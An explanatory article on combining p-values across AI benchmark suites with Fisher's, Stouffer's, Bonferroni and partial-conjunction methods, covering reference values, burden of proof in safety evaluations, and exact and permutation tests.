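# Combining p-values across AI benchmarks with Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

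## What a combined p-value is and why evaluators might want one

A combined p-value is a single probability that summarises the results of several separate statistical tests. Statisticians developed the main methods for calculating one between the 1930s and the 1950s, and researchers in psychology, genetics and physics use them to pool studies whose raw data they cannot easily merge. People who evaluate AI models have a similar problem, because they often need to give a single verdict on a model's results across a suite of benchmarks whose scores come in different units. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with one rule for scoring the answers. Fisher's method and Stouffer's method, the two best known, take one p-value from each benchmark and return one p-value for the suite.

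This section uses a hypothetical example in which an evaluator tests one model on three benchmarks. The first measures the pass rate on 500 programming problems, the second uses a judge model to score each of 12,000 answers from 1 to 10, and the third records the time taken to complete each of 40 tasks. Before testing, the developer set a reference value for each benchmark: a 60% pass rate, an average judge score of 7.00, and an average time of 45 minutes. The model passes 64% of the problems, averages a score of 7.03, and takes 42 minutes on average. The evaluator must make a single decision, based on all three results, about whether the model improves on the reference values.

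### Why the raw scores do not average

The mean of 0.64, 7.03 and 42 is 16.6. It becomes 2.8 if the evaluator records time in hours instead of minutes, or 37.7 if time stays in minutes but the pass rate is written as 64 instead of 0.64. None of these means measures a real quantity. A slower model would also get a higher mean, even though a longer time is a worse result and a higher pass rate is a better one.

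Real suites are just as mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists 81.2% on one set of software problems in the same column of its capabilities summary as a rating of 1853 on a test of professional work. It also reports a score between 0 and 1 on 34 very long engineering tasks, a percentage on an exam of 2,500 questions, and behavioural ratings from 1 to 10 over about 4,150 automated investigations.

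When tasks are scored on different scales, the task with the largest scale tends to decide a ranking based on summed scores. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of three systems on six tasks, where lower scores are better. Systems A, B and C have totals of 16.72, 19.61 and 20.23, so A ranks first and C last. But on one task they score 10, 13 and 15, while no score on any other task exceeds 5. Without that task, the totals are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, which reverses the ranking.

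The usual remedy is to rescale every score to run from 0 to 1, but this only partly solves the problem. To rescale the completion time, the evaluator must choose a worst case. With a limit of 60 minutes, the model's 42 minutes become 0.30, and with a limit of 120 minutes they become 0.65. Nothing in the data favours either limit. Colombo and colleagues add that some metrics have no upper bound, and that rescaling ignores how hard each task is. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) averages normalised metrics, but notes that normalising does not make them fully comparable and treats the result as a descriptive index only.

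Even scores in the same unit can be misleading to compare, because they may measure different things. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, scored the model Gemma-4 in two ways on the same questions from one multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma-4 got 45.7% when its answer was the letter extracted from its written response, and 86.6% when its answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

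Ranking models on each metric removes the problem of differing units, but the combined rankings can be circular. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared each pair of models in a public benchmark of 57 exam subjects by majority vote across three metrics (accuracy, response time and answer length). On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When they searched over sets of three metrics, they found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, though they also identified conditions under which the circles disappear. Even then, rankings show which model is ahead of which, while the evaluator here has only one model and a set of reference values.

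### The parts of a single test

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the evaluator sets up to see whether the data contradict it. For the programming benchmark, the null hypothesis is that the model's true pass rate is 60% or lower on the wider pool of problems that the 500 represent.

The model passed 64% of the 500 problems, but another 500 from the same pool would have given a slightly different pass rate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. If the true rate is 60% and the problems are independent draws, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. It does not depend only on the number of trials. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for a benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, about double that of another benchmark with a similar number of trials. On two-thirds of the scientific tasks, a given model succeeded either at least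 80% of the time or at most 20%, so most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the benchmark.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The observed rate here is 4 points, or 1.83 standard errors, above the reference value, and under the normal distribution the chance of a result at least that high is 0.034. This is a one-sided p-value, because only high pass rates are evidence against the null. A two-sided p-value counts departures in both directions. The standard method, described by Hemerik (2026) in *Multiple Testing*, is to compute the p-value for each direction and double the smaller, which gives 0.068 here. A model that passed only 56% would have the same two-sided p-value, but its one-sided p-value would be 0.966. An evaluator who combines two-sided p-values therefore loses the information about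 whether the model did better or worse than the reference value.

A z-score is a one-sided p-value converted to the scale of the standard normal distribution, where smaller p-values give larger z-scores. A p-value of 0.5 becomes a z-score of 0, the 0.034 above becomes 1.83, and 0.966 becomes −1.83. Physicists often report results as z-scores. Cousins (2007), in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*, notes that a z-score of 5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000003.

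Suppose the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. The false alarm rate is how often this rule rejects a true null. For a model whose true pass rate is exactly 60%, that is about one time in twenty. Power is how often the rule rejects a null that is false in some stated way. If the true pass rate is 65%, power is roughly 75% on a benchmark of 500 problems and roughly 25% on a benchmark of 100. The main statistical reason to combine p-values is that a suite of small benchmarks can contain a real difference that a test on any one of them would probably not detect.

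Each p-value to be combined is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the null is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody picked the analysis for its result. If the developer reports the best of several runs, or if test problems leaked into the training data, a small p-value may reflect that rather than ability.

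The results below come from applying the same steps to all three benchmarks. They all use the normal approximation, with assumed standard deviations of 1.8 points for the judge scores and 16 minutes for the times.

| Benchmark | Items | Reference value | Result | Standard error | z-score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 500 | 60% | 64% | 2.2 points | 1.83 | 0.034 |
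| Judge score, 1 to 10 | 12,000 | 7.00 | 7.03 | 0.016 | 1.83 | 0.034 |
| Completion time | 40 | 45 min | 42 min | 2.5 min | 1.19 | 0.12 |

The last column has no percentages, judge points or minutes because a p-value replaces each benchmark's own unit with a probability under the null hypothesis. These probabilities are comparable across benchmarks in a way that the scores are not.

### Why p-values share a scale

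The comparison works because, if the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic varies continuously, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a p-value of 0.9 is no more typical than one of 0.1.

For any probability c, such as 0.05, there is a threshold that the test statistic reaches or passes with probability exactly c when the null is true. The p-value is c or less exactly when the statistic reaches or passes that threshold, so the chance of a p-value of c or less is also c. Since this holds for every c, the p-value is uniformly distributed under the null. In the constructed suite, the threshold for c = 0.05 is a pass rate of about 63.6%, a judge score of about 7.03, or a completion time of about 41 minutes. These thresholds are in different units, but a model exactly at the reference values would reach each of them one time in twenty.

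A combination rule is a formula that turns several p-values into one, without using the benchmarks' own units. Cousins describes the general procedure for two p-values, which starts by plotting one against the other. If both nulls are true and the tests are independent, repeated experiments scatter points evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The analyst chooses a function of the two p-values that is small when the evidence against the nulls is strong. The combined p-value is the share of the square on which this function is at least as small as the value observed.

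When a benchmark counts passes, its p-value is not exactly uniform under the null, because a count moves in steps. With ten items and a null pass rate of 50%, the probability of eight or more passes is 0.055 and the probability of nine or more is 0.011, so an evaluator who rejects at 0.05 has a false alarm rate of about 1%. Such a p-value is still valid by Hemerik's definition, which requires that the chance of a p-value of c or less under the null is never more than c. But it is conservative, which reduces power somewhat. With 500 items, the steps are small enough to matter little.

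### The global null and the Bonferroni rule

The null hypothesis of a combined test is usually the global null, the hypothesis that the null is true on every benchmark in the suite. For the constructed suite, the global null is that the model is no better than the reference value on programming, judged quality or speed. If the global null is false, at least one of the three separate nulls is false, but rejecting it does not show which.

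Rejecting the global null whenever at least one p-value is 0.05 or below gives too many false positives. With five independent benchmarks and every null true, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni rule, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and uses the product, capped at 1, as the p-value for the global null. If every null is true in k tests, each p-value has at most a 0.05/k probability of being 0.05/k or below, so the probability that at least one of them is that small is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.05. This holds even if the benchmarks are not independent, which makes the Bonferroni rule a useful fallback.

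In the constructed suite, the rule gives 3 × 0.034, or about 0.10, so the evaluator would not reject the global null at 0.05. The rule uses only the smallest p-value, even though all three results are in the same direction. If the three results are independent, Fisher's method gives about 0.007 and Stouffer's about 0.003, because both also use the other two p-values. The gap between 0.10 and 0.003 makes these methods attractive in practice, but it is harder to say how much of that gap remains when the benchmarks are not independent.

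### Origins of the methods

The first method appears to be L. H. C. Tippett's, from 1931. Like Bonferroni's, it uses only the smallest p-value, but it computes that value's exact distribution for independent tests, which gives 0.098 for the constructed suite where Bonferroni gives 0.102. Ronald Fisher published his method in the 1932 edition of his handbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. In a later edition, quoted by Cousins, he described several tests of which few or none are significant alone, though their probabilities are "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by chance", and he allowed for data "of very different kinds". Karl Pearson independently proposed the same test in 1933 and learned of Fisher's version from his son Egon only after his own paper was in type. Stouffer's method comes from a footnote in *The American Soldier* (1949), a study by the sociologist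 Samuel Stouffer and colleagues. To test whether soldiers with a better attitude had a better chance of promotion, they combined z-scores from three groups and found a positive effect at the 5% level.

### What the conversion throws away

The first two rows of the table have the same p-value, 0.034. One is a difference of 4 percentage points on 500 programming problems, which a developer might well care about. The other is a difference of 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, which hardly anyone reading the answers would notice, and its p-value is that low only because there are 12,000 answers. A rule that uses only p-values treats the two results the same, because a p-value alone doesn't show how large the difference is or how much data is behind it. Weights can restore some of the information about the amount of data.

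Readers tend to mistake a significant result for an important one. Greenland and colleagues list this among common misinterpretations, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found it widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Readers are probably more likely to make this mistake with a combined p-value than with a single one, because no single difference accompanies it for them to inspect.

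An evaluator may not need to combine p-values at all. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, write that the practice is popular when the underlying data are no longer available or are difficult to combine. An evaluator who has run the suite has every item score, so only the second reason applies, and only to the extent that the units are incompatible. Cousins recommends going back to the primary data where possible. He calls the question of how best to combine two p-values ill-posed because the answer depends on what one expects to see if the null is false. For an evaluator, that depends on the decision the test has to support.

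## Stating the hypothesis that the decision needs

Before calculating any p-value, an evaluator has to choose a reference value for each benchmark and decide what the combined test should establish about the suite. The second choice can matter more than the choice between Fisher's and Stouffer's methods. The same four p-values can give a combined p-value of 0.004 or 0.60, depending on whether the evaluator wants to support a claim about at least one benchmark or about all of them.

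### Choosing the reference values

An evaluator who compares two models measures each model's score against the other's. If there is only one model, the evaluator has to choose a reference value for every benchmark, which can be a baseline model's score, a human score or a fixed limit.

A baseline model is often the most convenient choice because the evaluator can run both models on the same items under the same scoring rule, and does not have to decide what a good score would be. But the result is only relative, so a model passes if it is no more dangerous than a dangerous baseline. If each release only has to be about as safe as the one before, small increases in risk can add up over several releases. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, restricts the choice of baseline. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security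 Chapter*, a "safe reference model" must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also have good information about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.

Comparing a model with a human score gives the result a meaning outside the suite, but the human score is an estimate too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, when they answered questions in their own sub-areas. Another group of virologists would have averaged somewhat differently, so a test that treats 22.1% as exact overstates the evidence. A model that answers the whole test also faces a different mix of questions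 from any one expert.

A fixed limit has no sampling error, but somebody has to justify it. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, takes an example from the textile industry, where a standard for upholstery fabric sets limits on nine properties. For instance, the fabric must have a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, withstand 15,000 cycles of abrasion and pass a flammability test. Like the scores in a benchmark suite, these properties are measured in different units, but each has its own limit, so the buyer doesn't have to convert them to a common scale.

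The buyer can avoid a common metric only because someone has chosen a limit for every property. An evaluator must likewise choose a reference value for every benchmark, and these choices have large effects. In the earlier example, the programming result had a p-value of 0.034 against a reference value of 60%. It would be 0.18 against 62% and 0.003 against 58%. An evaluator who sets a strict reference value on one benchmark and a lenient one on another has largely decided which will affect the combined result more. The advantage over rescaling scores is that the evaluator can state and defend each choice in the benchmark's own unit.

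### Four questions about a suite

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on four independent benchmarks and gets one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Only the first is strong evidence against its null hypothesis. The table lists four questions the evaluator might ask about these results.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model better on at least one benchmark? | It is better on none | Global test (Bonferroni) | 0.004 |
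| Is it better overall? | Its expected z-scores add up to zero or less | Directional sum (Stouffer) | 0.025 |
| Is it better on at least two benchmarks? | It is better on one at most | Partial conjunction (Bonferroni) | 0.60 |
| Is it better on all four? | It is no better on at least one | All-must-pass test | 0.60 |

When the evaluator wants to know whether anything has changed, it makes sense to ask about at least one benchmark. The null hypothesis is then the global null, and the Bonferroni rule gives a p-value of 4 × 0.001 = 0.004. With two-sided p-values, the question would be only whether the model differs from a reference value on at least one benchmark. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) warns that a test can reject a global null even when it cannot reject any of the separate nulls. Fisher's method does this in the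 earlier three-benchmark suite if the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction to the separate tests.

If the question is whether the model is better overall, good and bad results can cancel. The evaluator adds up the z-scores and checks whether the total is higher than chance would explain. If the last three p-values had been 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value would still be 0.004, but the z-scores would add up to a negative number, giving a combined p-value of 0.80. A significant total doesn't prove that the improvement is widespread. In the original example, the three weaker results alone would give a combined p-value of 0.31, so the 0.025 for all four comes almost entirely from one benchmark.

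An evaluator who needs the improvement to be widespread has to test whether it holds on several benchmarks or on all of them, and the evidence for that here is very weak. Because the p-values in the table differ so much, the evaluator should choose the hypothesis before seeing the results, since someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that suits the data.

### Counting benchmarks with partial conjunction

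Partial conjunction tests whether at least u of k null hypotheses are false, where the evaluator chooses u. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, describe the standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published in 2008. The evaluator drops the u − 1 smallest p-values and applies an ordinary global test to the rest. For "at least two" in the example, the evaluator drops 0.001 and multiplies the smallest remaining p-value, 0.20, by 3, the number of p-values left, which gives 0.60.

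To see why the method works, suppose the model is really better on at most one benchmark, so at least three of the four p-values come from true nulls. If the real improvement produced the smallest p-value, dropping it leaves those three, and a global test on them has its usual false alarm rate. If another p-value was the smallest, the remaining three are, rank for rank, at least as large as the three from true nulls, so a rejection is even less likely. This argument requires a combination rule whose combined p-value never falls when an individual p-value rises. Wang and Owen prove that tests without this property can always achieve higher power, but they consider most of them too unreasonable to use.

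An evaluator can also use the method to find a lower bound on how many benchmarks have a real difference. The evaluator tests "at least one", then "at least two", and so on, and stops at the first test that does not reject. The bound is the number in the last claim whose test rejected, and at the 0.05 level it is too high at most 5% of the time. In the example, the bound is one. The p-value for "at least three" is 2 × 0.40, or 0.80, which is higher than the 0.60 for "all four" even though "all four" is the stronger claim. The evaluator therefore raises any p-value that is lower than the one before it to match, and reports 0.80 for both.

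Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) introduced partial conjunction to language processing in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. Researchers in the field often counted the datasets on which one system beat another with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 independent datasets on which two systems were equally good. Counting this way produced at least one false difference in 96% of 1,000 runs, compared with 2.1% for partial conjunction with Fisher's method and 0.1% with Bonferroni's. When they repeated the simulation with two correlated groups of 33 datasets each, the error rate rose to 23% with Fisher's method and was just below 5% with Bonferroni's. They advise using Fisher's method if the datasets are independent and Bonferroni's otherwise.

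They also applied the method to published comparisons in four areas. The parsing comparisons, in which systems work out the grammar of sentences, used seven genres of English text. In the tagging comparison, systems labelled words in 23 languages as nouns, verbs and so on. In the sentiment comparison, systems trained on Amazon reviews of one product category and then classified reviews of another. The last comparison measured how well two sets of word vectors matched human ratings of word similarity.

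| Comparison | Datasets | Simple count | Bonferroni count | Fisher count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing: Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing: Mate and Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Tagging: MIMICK and CHAR→TAG | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment: AE-SCL-SR and MSDA | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Word similarity: word2vec and GloVe | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Only the Bonferroni count is valid for sentiment and word similarity, because their datasets overlap. For example, each set of test reviews appears in three of the sentiment comparisons. Using the Bonferroni count for sentiment lowers the number of datasets with a demonstrated difference from ten to six.

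In the comparison of Mate and Redshift, Fisher's method finds at least five differences even though only two p-values are below 0.05. To test "at least five", the evaluator drops the four smallest p-values, which leaves 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. None of these is significant alone, but three independent p-values this small are unlikely to occur together by chance, and Fisher's method combines them into about 0.045. For "at least six", the combined p-value is 0.083, so the evaluator can't claim more than five differences.

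The Fisher count does not identify the five genres. To identify individual datasets, Dror and colleagues use Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. With this method, they identify only one genre on which Mate beats Redshift, news magazines.

For the tagging results, Dror and colleagues state a one-sided null hypothesis, that MIMICK is no better than CHAR→TAG, and name six languages in which they say MIMICK outperforms it. In three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), CHAR→TAG has the higher accuracy in their own table. MIMICK is ahead in only 13 of the 23 languages, fewer than the 16 counted using Fisher's method. The p-values seem to have been two-sided, so the count is better read as the number of languages in which the two systems differ. An evaluator who wants to count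 improvements has to start from one-sided p-values.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites Dror and colleagues, but much of the later work on partial conjunction was in statistics. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) deals with settings such as genetics, where researchers test thousands of variants in several studies. It describes how researchers can avoid choosing u in advance by selecting variants with a global test and then reporting, for each one, a lower bound on the number of studies with an effect. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) develops a more powerful test that can be used, for example, to check whether independent studies corroborate a finding. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) controls the expected share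 of false discoveries when researchers run many such tests.

Dror and colleagues recommend counting the datasets that show an effect mainly when the datasets differ in kind, for example in language or domain. If the datasets are similar enough to merge into one, they think it is more appropriate to ask whether there is an effect on at least one dataset.

### Requiring every benchmark to pass

The null hypothesis of the all-must-pass test is that the model falls short on at least one benchmark. The test rejects this null only if every benchmark is significant on its own, so the test's p-value is the largest p-value in the suite. Statisticians call the null a union null and the test an intersection-union test.

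Berger gives a short proof that none of the four tests needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. If the model falls short on the second benchmark, the evaluator can wrongly pass it only if that benchmark's test rejects a true null, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other three tests must also reject, which cannot make the error more likely. The same argument applies whichever benchmark the model falls short on, so the evaluator does not need to know which one it is.

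The proof holds however the results are related, so the false alarm rate would be at most 5% even if the benchmarks shared half their items. A global test needs a correction because any of its four component tests can cause a false alarm on its own. As *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains, the all-must-pass rule gives the researcher only one opportunity to wrongly reject the union null.

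The false alarm rate reaches 5% when the model only just falls short on one benchmark and is far better than required on all the others. If the model is exactly at the reference value on two independent benchmarks, the rate is at most 0.25%. Berger also uses an older theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, no other test is more powerful among those that never change a product's result from pass to fail when its measurements improve. The test can still have low power, because one small or noisy benchmark can block a pass.

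Berger thought it would be very difficult to build a realistic joint statistical model of the nine fabric properties, since some are counts, some are continuous measurements and some are probably correlated. Testing each property alone is easy. AI researchers can use the method for the same reason. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), for example, requires a modified image generator to be no worse than its baseline, within a set margin, on both of two benchmarks, and applies no correction for the number of tests. At the tightest budget tested, the paper's method met both requirements, while a simpler alternative did not.

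The guarantee is meaningful only if each test addresses its own part of the claim. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes this point about medical studies, where two analyses can look like tests of one treatment effect but measure effects in different groups of patients. A model could pass every benchmark in an AI suite and still have a weakness that none of them measures.

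### Which hypothesis carries the burden of proof

A test limits only how often the evaluator wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, so the choice of null determines which error is limited. If the null is that the model is safe, the test limits how often the evaluator flags a safe model, but a small test may miss a dangerous one most of the time. If the null is that the model is dangerous, the test limits how often the evaluator clears a dangerous model, but a small test tends not to clear safe ones.

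Toxicologists have argued about this choice for years. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, distinguishes "proof of hazard", which starts by assuming that a substance is harmless, from "proof of safety", which starts by assuming that it is harmful. He notes that standard toxicity studies aim to show harmlessness yet nearly always use proof of hazard, which he calls inadequate. The traditional wastewater test in the United States has the null hypothesis that the discharge is not toxic, according to *Module 6* (2024), a training course from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's newer test starts by assuming that the discharge is toxic. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper critical of the change, objects that this presumption makes false permit violations more likely. A regulator who presumes toxicity does have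 to accept more false violations or require larger tests.

Suppose a model gives no harmful outputs in response to 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, the p-value is 1, so there is no evidence of danger. But this does not establish safety because, as Hemerik puts it, not rejecting a null hypothesis means making no claim. If the null is that the model is dangerous, the conclusion depends on what harm rate counts as dangerous. If it is 1% or more, a dangerous model would have at most a 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.005, chance of giving no harmful outputs, and the evaluator can reject the null. If it is 0.1% or more, that chance could be as high as 0.59, and the same result is very weak evidence against danger.

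Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. After examining eight evaluation suites, Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

With several benchmarks, the evaluator has to choose whether to presume the model safe or dangerous, and whether the null hypothesis covers every benchmark or at least one. An evaluator looking for any sign of danger should test the global null that the model is safe on every benchmark. To show that the model is safe, the evaluator should instead start from the null that it is dangerous on at least one benchmark and use the all-must-pass test.

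Using a global test to clear a model as safe is a serious mistake. Suppose the four benchmarks in the example measure dangerous capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action. Each null is that the model exceeds the safe limit, and the p-values are again 0.001, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Fisher's method gives 0.011, which is evidence against the null that the model is dangerous in all four areas. Only the biology result gives any real reason to reject that null, and the model could still be highly dangerous in the other three areas. A developer could also get a smaller p-value by adding a benchmark on which every model is obviously safe. The all-must-pass test gives 0.60, and adding an easy benchmark cannot lower it.

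AI developers sometimes treat danger as the working assumption. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold related to biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines a later case in which Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Because that is a claim of safety, it needs evidence against danger. A formal test may be only part of such a decision. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

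The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to an all-must-pass test. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if, among other conditions, its scores on the relevant capability benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires. The provision sets no significance level, and a model could score lower on a small benchmark by luck. But developers are supposed to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". If they do, a noisier benchmark makes the exemption harder to get.

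## Getting a valid p-value from each benchmark

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods do not correct an invalid p-value. If the test on one benchmark rejects true null hypotheses too often, the combined test usually will too, and small errors on several benchmarks add up. The evaluator therefore needs a test that suits each benchmark's data and a procedure that does not depend on the results.

The table shows suitable tests for the common cases. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically chooses a test in much the same way when comparing two models.

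| Comparison | Right-or-wrong items | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| One model and a fixed limit | Exact binomial test | One-sample t-test |
| Two models, same items | Exact McNemar test | Paired t-test or permutation test |
| Two models, different items | Two-proportion z-test | Welch's t-test |

If a benchmark has several metrics for the same answers, the evaluator should choose one of them in advance, because their p-values are dependent.

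### Testing one model against a fixed limit

If a model's true pass rate equals the limit and the items are independent, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. The p-value from the exact binomial test is the probability, under that distribution, of at least as many passes as observed. In the earlier programming example, the model passed 320 of 500 problems against a limit of 60%. The exact p-value is 0.037, close to the 0.034 from the normal approximation.

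The gap can be much wider on a small benchmark. Suppose a model passes all 20 items and the limit is 90%. The exact p-value is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. An evaluator who estimates the standard error from the scores gets zero, because all the scores are the same, and the z-score is then infinite. Calculating the standard error from the 90% limit avoids this, but the resulting p-value of 0.068 is still well below the exact one.

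Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it as the standard way to calculate uncertainty on benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% confidence intervals based on this approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They found similar problems when comparing two models and when questions were related.

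Bowyer and colleagues consider exact binomial intervals wider than necessary and prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation for proportions. The exact test still seems the safer default for combining p-values, because its false alarm rate never exceeds the stated level if the items are independent, and a Bayesian interval doesn't directly provide a p-value.

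### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model is less accurate than the old one on a benchmark of 200 items. The old version gets 140 right and the new version gets 132 right. Both get the same 130 items right and the same 58 wrong. The other 12 are flips, items that only one version gets right. Ten are losses, which only the old version gets right, and two are gains, which only the new version gets right.

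Let b be the number of losses, c the number of gains, d the number of items both versions get right, and N the total number of items. The old version's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the new version's is (c + d)/N. The items on which the versions agree cancel out when we subtract, so the difference is (b − c)/N.

If the versions have the same true accuracy, any given item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Each of the b + c flips is therefore a loss with probability one-half, and the number of losses follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b losses:

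p = P(B ≥ b), where B ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

In the example, the 12 flips can divide into losses and gains in 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely ways. Of these, 66 have ten losses, 12 have eleven and one has twelve, so the p-value is 79/4,096, or 0.019. If the new version is better, ten or more losses are less likely, so the test is also valid for the null hypothesis that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one.

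This is an exact, one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. To test for an improvement, an evaluator counts gains instead of losses. If there are no flips, the p-value is 1.

If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points and the p-value would be 0.20. Much of that apparent uncertainty comes from variation in item difficulty, which is the same for both versions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with accuracy around 50% and flips on 10% of items, the unpaired standard error is about 2.2 times too large, so an unpaired test would need about five times as many items for the same power.

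Pairing helps less when the models are less alike. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between their item scores. (For a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a reduction of one-half, not the one-third in his worked example.) *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing. But in a single test of whether the six models differed at all, accounting for the shared questions reduced the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

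### Graded scores and repeated runs

For graded scores, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in the standard error. The test works well if there are many items or if the differences are roughly normal.

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If the two models are interchangeable on every item, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The evaluator randomly reverses the signs of the differences, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how often the result is at least as large as the real average. If there are five items and all five differences favour the same model, only one of the 32 possible sets of signs gives an average that large, so the one-sided p-value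 is 1/32, or 0.031. Being interchangeable is a stronger condition than having equal average scores, because a model that usually scores slightly higher than the other but occasionally scores far lower could have the same average.

The McNemar test requires pass/fail results, so using it on graded scores discards information. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, using a graded measure of overlap with correct answers. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. When they counted scores above 0.5 as passes, the p-value was 0.042.

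A permutation p-value should never be zero. Suppose the evaluator draws m random sets of signs, and r of them give an average at least as large as the real one. The fraction r/m is not a valid p-value, because it is zero whenever the real average is larger than all the random ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real average is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 averages, so it will be the largest with probability 1/(m + 1). With 1,000 random sets, an evaluator using r/m would report a p-value of zero about once in 1,001 tests of a true null.

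*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the correct p-value is (r + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random arrangements and r is the number that give a result at least as extreme as the real data. Adding 1 to each counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the conditions under which this p-value is exact. The correction matters most when m is small. With 20 random arrangements, rejecting whenever r/m is 0.05 or less gives a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

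A p-value of zero on one benchmark makes the combined p-value zero, whatever the value of m and however weak the evidence on the other benchmarks, because both Fisher's and Stouffer's methods turn it into an infinite value. The corrected formula prevents this by keeping each p-value at or above 1/(m + 1). This means that an evaluator who uses only 99 random sets cannot get a p-value below 0.01, even if the evidence on that benchmark is overwhelming.

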